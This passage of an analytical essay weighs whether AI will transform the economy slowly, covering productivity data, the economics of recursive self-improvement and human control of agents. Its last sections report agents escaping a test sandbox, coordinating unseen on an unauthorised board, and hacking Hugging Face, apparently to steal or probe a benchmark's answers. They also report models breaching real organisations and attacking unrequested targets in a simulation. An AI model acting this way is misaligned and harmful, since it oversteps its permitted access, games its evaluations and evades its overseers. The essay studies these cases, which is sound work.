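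If executing is 90% of a translation and AI does it 100 times faster, the project takes about 11% of the original time, which makes it nine times faster instead of 1.43. So Bun is compatible with the three layers, but it shows that their proportions differ greatly between projects. Many organisations put off replacing old software because rewriting it is expensive and risky. If agents can do this reliably for ordinary companies, one of the slowest parts of reorganisation could become much faster. Bun doesn't show that agents can do this, because such companies often have incomplete tests and nobody left who understands the old program.

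### Profits, productivity and jobs

Outside software, the evidence on reorganisation is much thinner and comes mostly from managers. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this if firms were adding agents to work they had not reorganised.

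There are other explanations for the flat profit figure. A firm that started scaling agents this spring would hardly see the result in its accounts by summer, and firms that compete on price may pass the savings on to customers. The figure also records only whether there was any effect, so it would stay at 37% even if the effect at those firms had doubled. "Scaling" can mean one department or the whole company. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, though that gives it little reason to understate the profits.

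Official productivity statistics don't depend on managers' opinions, but they can't yet detect an effect of the likely size. People use generative AI in about 6% of American working hours. If we assume, generously, that it makes those hours 25% more productive, output per hour in the whole economy rises by about 1.5%. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year. Quarterly figures vary by much more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 1.9% compared with a year earlier, and neither figure separates out AI's contribution.

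In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Computers did eventually raise productivity, but only after firms had reorganised. Reorganising may even lower measured productivity at first, because staff spend hours on training and new procedures that produce nothing to sell. So neither weak productivity growth nor one good year would settle whether a transformation is coming. Several years of productivity growth at double the usual rate, strongest in the industries that use AI most, would be hard to explain without AI.

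Employment data has added little evidence so far. Narayanan says that the number of software engineers is still growing, and that every company he and Kapoor examined that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure. The most worrying evidence is about beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a Stanford study updated in August 2026, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers, though the study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Remote work could explain part of the gap. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers may have come to prefer experienced staff regardless of AI. Comparing exposed jobs done in the office with those done at home would help separate the two causes. If AI is responsible, young people should be falling behind in both.

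### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

All of this assumes that people will reorganise the work, and at the same speed as in the past. Mounk challenged that assumption in his conversation with Narayanan. He accepted that existing companies find it hard to change, partly because they need someone to blame, but he suggested that new "AI-native" companies could be organised to rely much less on human judgment. He also asked what would prevent AI from deciding what to build and testing it reliably within three, five or ten years. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who share his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

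Some evidence supports Mounk's argument. The customer-support company moved most of its code review to AI in months, and AI helped far more with new projects than with old ones. New companies have no old projects, and nothing like the old buildings that factory owners had to replace before they could benefit from electric motors.

A new company built around AI doesn't have to reorganise existing staff, but it still needs customers and must work within their procedures and the law. Finding customers seems harder than producing software, since tens of thousands of additional apps reached the app stores each month and attracted no additional use. In fields such as medicine and law, new firms also need licences, insurance and the trust of people who could lose a great deal. Narayanan adds that professions hold much unwritten knowledge, which AI companies can't acquire in the laboratory.

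Two kinds of data would show whether AI is speeding up reorganisation. One is a repeat of Demirer's study with the agents of late 2026. If releases doubled, instead of rising by 30%, and people used the new software, AI would have moved well beyond coding. The other is how long companies take to benefit. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests. If similar companies starting in 2027 need only three months, and their code quality holds up for a few years, either better models or AI's help with the transition will have shortened the delay.

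The most informative data would come from comparing firms by age. Statistical agencies already record when firms were founded, how many people they employ and what they sell. If AI-native companies can skip the slow stage, firms founded since 2023 should be taking market share from older rivals unusually quickly, with far fewer employees per dollar of sales, including in fields outside software such as accounting, insurance and freight. If new firms use AI heavily but grow no faster than new firms used to, the slow part lies outside the firm, as the thesis holds.

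## Whether AI research is automating itself

AI companies face few obstacles to rebuilding their own work around AI, and unlike other firms, they may get a better AI by doing so, which can help them build the next one. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander called this "our key point of disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor, who concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

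People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor without help from people. Others apply it to any use of AI in improving AI, which has gone on for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. It calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

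### When progress would sustain itself

Their model is a loop in which better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI with the same computing power, the more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The outcome depends on how strongly each step affects the next, which economists measure with elasticities. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% rise in one quantity causes a 2% rise in another.

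The model has three main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level, so doubling it halves the computing power needed. Research effort combines the work of people and AI agents with the computing power for experiments. Capability is e raised to the power of an AI's score on the Epoch index, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7.

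| Elasticity | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r | Eventual rise in algorithmic efficiency when research effort rises by 1% | About 1 |
| s | Rise in research effort when capability rises by 1% | Unknown |
| c | Rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% | About 6.5 |

The acceleration sustains itself if

r × s × c > 1

Suppose a discovery makes algorithms 1% more efficient. If the three elasticities multiply to 0.5, the extra research that follows adds another 0.5%, the round after that adds 0.25%, and the total never exceeds 2%. If they multiply to 1.2, every round adds more than the one before, and progress speeds up without outside help.

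The value of r already allows for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances. In industries from farming to chipmaking, steady progress has required more and more researchers. In this model, progress could therefore slow even if AI did all AI research, if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI improved. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The model also allows progress to accelerate by itself while people still do part of the work.

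### The rough calculation

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so r equals 1. They estimate c by comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them, assuming that better algorithms and more computing power raise capability in the same way.

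They have almost no evidence for the remaining parameter, s. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, s has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude had raised their output fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold increase over the same period.

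The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and people's work is only part of research effort, so the true gain may be well under 9% per point. But that figure is an average over 16 points, and the gain may have risen recently. If all of it had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think s is probably increasing.

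The result depends just as much on r. The paper cites estimates of yearly growth in the largest models' algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5 to 10 times, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. If research effort triples every year, as the paper assumes, these estimates give very different thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
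|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their assumption) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than the table shows. Effort probably has grown that fast recently, because OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

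So the calculation can't rule a self-sustaining acceleration in or out. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Companies could narrow the range by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

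A loop too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, so a doubling would not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining. At 9% per point, the three elasticities multiply to a little under 0.6. If the elasticities stayed at those values and companies kept adding people and chips at the same rate, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without the loop.

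### What could weaken the loop

The elasticities may also fall as AI improves. Agents can propose many experiments, but a company needs chips to run them, so better agents add little when chips are scarce. Some improvements in algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms would raise capability only as long as there was enough computing power to exploit them, so progress would stop if computing power stopped growing.

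AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls by 45%, and it could never fall by more than half, however efficient that process became. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI improved the other process as well. The same arithmetic limits how much a software project speeds up when only the coding gets faster.

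Data could be another limit, although AI may be able to help produce it by designing the practice tasks on which new models train.

The loop could also keep running but improve only narrow capabilities. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results software can check, such as writing code, proving theorems and speeding up training runs, but not at tasks that are harder to check. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all of AI's capabilities.

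### What the companies measure

The companies publish measures of how much of their work AI does, in several cases as judged by AI, but not the figures needed to calculate s.

| Measure | Latest figure | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic's system for tracing code |
| New code at Google that AI generated | 50%, 2026 | Alphabet, Google's parent company |
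| Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4 times, March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff |
| Open-ended Claude Code sessions that succeeded | 76%, May 2026 | Claude |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models, from internal records |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | OpenAI's usage data |

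Claude's share of the code reaching Anthropic's main codebase was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This measure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company says its tracing has gaps. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. These differences in definition make it hard to compare companies. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. That fits the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released.

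Anthropic's index of AI-led research addresses the question more directly. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so almost all of the increase came in the five months to August.

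This is a very fast change in how people work, but it is weak evidence of how much faster research became. If the work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time and supervision. The ratings may also be biased. Anthropic's models used Slack messages and other internal documents to judge how much of the work Claude had led. A model might overrate its own contribution, or staff might write more about the work they do with agents. Anthropic could test for both by having outsiders rate a sample of the same records.

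In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as an AI that can do a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the company's agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a workday to the total. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four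 to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of cases. High-level planning was a very small part of the agents' work.

Some of the evidence on AI's research judgment is weaker than it looks. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked several models to propose the next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because people went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models are improving, but these results don't show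 that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

The clearest results come from tasks scored by a fixed measure. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is strong evidence that AI can run the narrow version of the loop, at least on a small scale.

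### Agents on unpublished research questions

Most real research has no fixed score, so Narayanan's team and its collaborators designed a test that relies on expert judgment. Narayanan said in his July keynote that agents get a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem from a paper that researchers have written but not yet made public, so the agents can't look up the answer. The judges have thought about the problem for months.

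*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reported the first results that same month. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

Another experiment seems to point the other way. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had taken about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to decide what would count as a good answer.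 The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Two rejected papers are too few to measure how often agents fail, and authors may judge another answer to their own question harshly. The test also predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Researchers could repeat it every few months on new unpublished papers, mixing in some human-written papers and not telling the judges who wrote which. That would show whether agents' judgment is improving as quickly as their engineering.

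### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic's threshold for the overall effect is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. As of early October 2026, it had not found one. A month later, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up.

That is very close to the threshold, but only the part of the speed-up that AI caused counts toward it. If AI caused two thirds of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. METR's confidence interval is wide enough for Anthropic to be on either side of the threshold. The estimate also covers only about a year, so a temporary spurt could produce the same figure.

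Growth in computing power could also explain part of the speed-up. Todd considered the jump to Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. An unusually large increase in computing power for training might have caused the jump, and the company might not be able to keep increasing it at that rate. In the loop model, computing power would be an outside input, so a jump it caused would not be evidence of whether AI was speeding itself up.

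The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. The company reported that between January and July its agents generally became more successful at each level of difficulty, as judged by an AI classifier, on tasks whose outcome it could establish. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The results are hard to interpret partly because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so a flat success rate doesn't necessarily mean flat ability. OpenAI tries to correct for this by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person.

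The staff surveys are inconclusive. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's poor record at estimating AI's effect on their own work. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. By the condition above, METR was right that full automation is the wrong threshold.

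### Four kinds of progress

Narayanan argued in his keynote that even if the loop does sustain itself, it would not bring the transformation most people in AI expect. He said they treat four kinds of progress as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argued that none of these implies any of the others.

In a modest sense, recursive self-improvement could mean that a company has a model suggest thousands of small changes to its successor, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. Narayanan called this "glorified hyperparameter search", a trial-and-error search for better settings, which researchers automated long ago. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by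 the end of 2028 at 60%. His prediction could come true in the modest sense without much else changing.

Humanlike AI would need abilities that software can't easily check, and Narayanan's main example is creativity. When people work on a hard problem, they improve the way they represent it, so they can sleep on it and come back better able to solve it. He says today's AI can't do this, though he presents his explanation as a hypothesis that needs testing. Favaro and Clark answer that AI research depends little on flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a good answer as long as small improvements remain, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that these may quickly become harder to find.

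Narayanan thinks today's models are already capable enough to gradually transform the economy. The remaining barriers are unreliability, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, professional knowledge that isn't written down, and regulations that often forbid useful applications. A better model next week wouldn't remove them. He is unusual in considering the transformation almost certain and almost independent of the race between AI companies.

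He expects superintelligence to run into limits in the world itself. Developing a medical treatment often takes clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Where people are not yet near such limits, he thinks better tools, including AI, will keep improving what they can do.

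Anthropic agrees with part of this argument. Favaro and Clark write that "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", and that bottlenecks will determine how quickly most people see change, even if AI improves itself as fast as its computers allow. One such bottleneck has already appeared at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Whether more capable AI could remove the limits

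Alexander replies that a superintelligent AI might need far less practice than today's systems and could help companies remove the remaining obstacles. This argument is more convincing for some limits than for others.

The case for automation is strongest for connecting AI to existing systems, which is mostly software work. Agents that can translate half a million lines of code in days might eventually do much of this work.

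Unwritten knowledge is harder for an AI to acquire. The AI Futures Project points out that people have a few hundred million conversations with ChatGPT a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to extract useful knowledge from them. It might learn a great deal, but the conversations usually leave out what happened next. A doctor who asks about a treatment plan seldom returns to report how the patient did. An AI that needs ten examples instead of ten million still needs those ten, and for many professions they are in the records of hospitals, law firms and insurers. Better algorithms reduce how much access to these records an AI company needs, but the company still has to persuade someone to grant it.

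In medicine, AI would probably raise the success rate of trials more than it would shorten them. If, to use invented figures, AI raised the share of candidate drugs that work from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. But each trial would still take years, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

Politics could speed up AI development or slow it down. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and it expects AI's influence on regulation to become another feedback loop. Such influence could speed up approvals. But as AI becomes more powerful, more people may try to stop it. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that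 Cunningham and colleagues cite. That opposition limits the supply of computing power, so it could slow the laboratories as well as their customers.

Much therefore depends on whether AI can become broadly superhuman inside the laboratory before it gets much practice in the real world. If it can, companies will have a powerful tool for weakening the limits outside the laboratory. If AI needs real-world practice to become broadly capable, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, it will have to get past many of those limits before it can help remove them, and self-improvement will mainly affect code, mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

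Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while optimizing its benchmark scores, might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and lets a model update itself as people use it. This discovery would do a lot to settle the question, since that is close to the ability Narayanan thinks AI lacks. An AI company could find the algorithm through the automated trial and error that he considers unimpressive, and the loop might then spread from narrow capabilities to broad ones. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm is within reach.

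This helps explain an apparent contradiction in Narayanan's position. He and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, yet he also told his audience that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work. These views are consistent if self-improvement makes a much broader advance more likely without guaranteeing it. A company's announcement that AI had built its own successor should then worry them less than rapid improvement in AI's work on tasks that software can't score, such as designing evaluations, which METR's staff judge.

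## How far AI agents act without human control

In their September 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the argument that AI will change the economy slowly from the argument that people can keep control of it. They say the two hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about AI's dangers. Slow adoption is therefore little evidence that people will stay in control. Better evidence about control came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

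### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have commercial reasons to keep people in charge of consequential decisions. Poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, and managers try a system on minor work before they trust it with anything important. Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI now writes most code but that a person is still responsible for what the customer receives. In his World Bank slides, he predicts that most work will eventually consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it.

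"AI as Normal Technology" argues that requiring a person to approve every action would, in most settings, destroy much of the benefit of automation. As a result, either the reviewer would start approving everything without looking or a less careful competitor would win. Other forms of oversight interfere less with the work. For example, engineers can follow the security principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs for its job.

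Markets and courts create pressure to do this, but only where people can trace the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. When a robotaxi hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was and the company can expect to pay, so it has a financial reason to make its cars safe. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to one company, and Narayanan told Mounk that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with them. Even so, he told O'Reilly that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary step such as pausing AI.

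The claim that control needs no scientific breakthrough depends on the difference between alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want, and control, which means limiting from outside what the model can do, even if its training has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be a brittle defence against misuse, because the model rarely has enough information about who is asking and why. They would rather rely on defences outside the model, and write that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

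*AI is not normal technology* disputes the commercial argument. It argues that AI companies are in a race and may tolerate errors to move faster. Some of their staff want to win because they care about safety and don't trust their rivals to be careful. It adds that a system doesn't have to fail often to be dangerous, since one failure could be enough.

This objection is stronger for some organisations than for others. A hospital loses little by waiting a year before letting AI make diagnoses, but an AI company that waits that long may lose its place in the market. If both sides are right about incentives, we would expect human control to be strongest in fields such as medicine and weakest inside AI companies. The record up to October 2026 roughly fits this pattern.

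### Medicine, law and driverless taxis

Doctors mostly use AI for work they can check, such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked it for second opinions on diagnoses, but models have become much stronger since, and the practice is probably more common now. Narayanan and Kapoor think second opinions are well worth exploring, because even an unreliable AI can help people find errors. They expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop most doctors from letting AI make the decision. More second opinions would not contradict the thesis unless doctors also started following AI's advice without judging it for themselves.

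The usual explanation for keeping people in charge is that they are better at the job, and radiology is a harder test of that explanation. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI. If he is right, better models alone won't remove the radiologist. But a doctor who signs diagnoses and no longer improves them provides little more control than a reviewer who approves everything without looking.

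Narayanan's slides similarly divide the uses of AI in law into processing information, such as summarising, translating and searching documents, and tasks that require reasoning and judgment, such as crafting an argument or interpreting a statute. A lawyer can open a document that a search returned and see whether it is relevant. But an invented precedent in a brief may reach a judge, and the lawyer who signed the brief has to answer for it. Lawyers could therefore use AI for most of their reading without giving up any control. The share of briefs and contracts that nobody checked would be a much better measure of control than the share of lawyers who use AI.

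Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI acting alone where mistakes can kill. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Tesla has a robotaxi service in Texas, including Austin, and Amazon's Zoox covers parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Waymo's cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and have 84% fewer crashes with cyclists and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. These are Waymo's own figures, though the article says analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

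Zipper (2026), in the Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers*, answers that we don't know. One reason is that deaths are rare. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was below one per 100 million. Injuries are far more common, so injury figures become reliable sooner.

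Driverless cars fit the thesis better than they might seem to. Companies let AI drive alone only after two decades of development on real roads, and they still restrict it to certain areas. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of gradual handover, in which people give a system more freedom as it proves reliable.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, also failed in the market after moving too fast. General Motors closed it after years of predicting that it would earn billions. The Autopian's *How Much Safer Do We Need Cars To Be Than Drivers* reports a theory from John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, that Cruise set its safety targets too low and then found it too expensive to raise them. Krafcik ran a rival, but at least one former Cruise executive agrees with him. The same article mentions a report that the Trump administration planned to waive safety-reporting standards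 for autonomous vehicles, which Tesla wanted. If companies stop reporting crashes, customers and courts will find it much harder to tell which cars are dangerous, and the market argument will be much weaker.

Agents that write software gained autonomy within months. Somewhat under half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved no human intervention, and the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied came to accept about a third of its code changes without human review. Managers accept this because programmers can usually undo a bad code change, unlike a break-in at another company.

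### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hendrix (2026) explains in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse such work. The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and took over a system that a customer of another company was running. From there, they entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

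The security expert Bruce Schneier published part of Hugging Face's account of the attack in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and compared it with an earlier accident. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents opened five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark's problems and solutions, and read some technical records of customers' searches. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, they also accessed several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

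Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and, according to SuperDataScience, relied largely on its own AI to detect and analyse it. Its staff used GLM-5.2 and other models that anyone can download to decipher what the agents had encrypted. The company reported the attack to the FBI and announced it publicly on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action, when it did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison.

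Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it ridiculous to dismiss the affair as a marketing stunt, as some people did, because OpenAI lost control of its models, didn't notice for several days and had to deal with law enforcement. The victim also went public first and couldn't name the attacker, which counts against a stunt.

The attack was larger than it first seemed. METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president, as writing that this "ecology" of agents had operated "undetected for weeks". Hugging Face had found the consequences within days,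 while OpenAI had missed the agents' activity for much longer.

Investigators disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions to cheat on the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents tried to do well on a test OpenAI had set them, in a way nobody had asked for.

### Anthropic's tests and the British simulation

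On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest test was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later, compared with about a week for the Hugging Face incident. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

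The two companies' disclosures are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Companies that look for incidents and admit to them will appear worse than companies that do neither, so these cases don't show how often agents break into other people's systems.

In tests that The Next Web reported on 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

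Nobody outside the simulation was affected, and customers don't normally get the model without its filters. Even so, this is the most worrying result of the year for the claim that control isn't hard, because the newer and more capable model did it more than four times as often. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A falling rate in the next few models under the same conditions would suggest that better training was solving the problem.

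### Whether worms are a precedent

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats the July attack as what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident". After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that complex systems inevitably produce failures, even with flawless management. The Foundation argues that society should welcome a failure that does little damage and reveals a weakness before an enemy exploits it. It also notes that Perrow meant to suggest that society might redesign or abandon such technologies. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, likewise sees a model "doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated".

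Narayanan and Kapoor had already offered computer worms as a precedent in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars of damage in the internet's early decades. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, releasing fixes faster and paying people to report vulnerabilities, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Attackers and defenders had the same tools for finding weaknesses, but defenders often gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

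Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They don't claim it was painless, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks today. They concede that slow diffusion offers no protection here, because attackers don't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

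The Foundation and Schneier both compare the July attack with the Morris worm of 1988, which also began as an experiment.

| | Morris worm | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intended experiment | A student wanted to measure the size of the network | OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability |
| Reach | About 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet | Hugging Face's internal systems and at least one other system |
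| Discovery | Administrators noticed within hours, as machines slowed to a halt | Hugging Face noticed, and OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents |
| Choice of target | Fixed in the program | Agents apparently inferred that Hugging Face held useful files |

Software has escaped its maker before, and on a much larger scale. Robert Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, realised he had lost control of his program when he found that even the university's machines were sluggish. A commission at Cornell found that he probably hadn't intended chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. One could say much the same of a company that makes its models more likely to hack and leaves them a way out of the test environment.

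The precedent fails in the last row of the table. Morris had written every step his worm could take, and a bug made it spread too fast, whereas nobody at OpenAI had written an instruction to look for the answers at Hugging Face. In that respect the agents resembled a human hacker, who tries another route when one fails. Defenders have long experience with hackers, but no earlier program had behaved like one against its owner's wishes. Electricity and the internet offer no parallel because neither selects a target.

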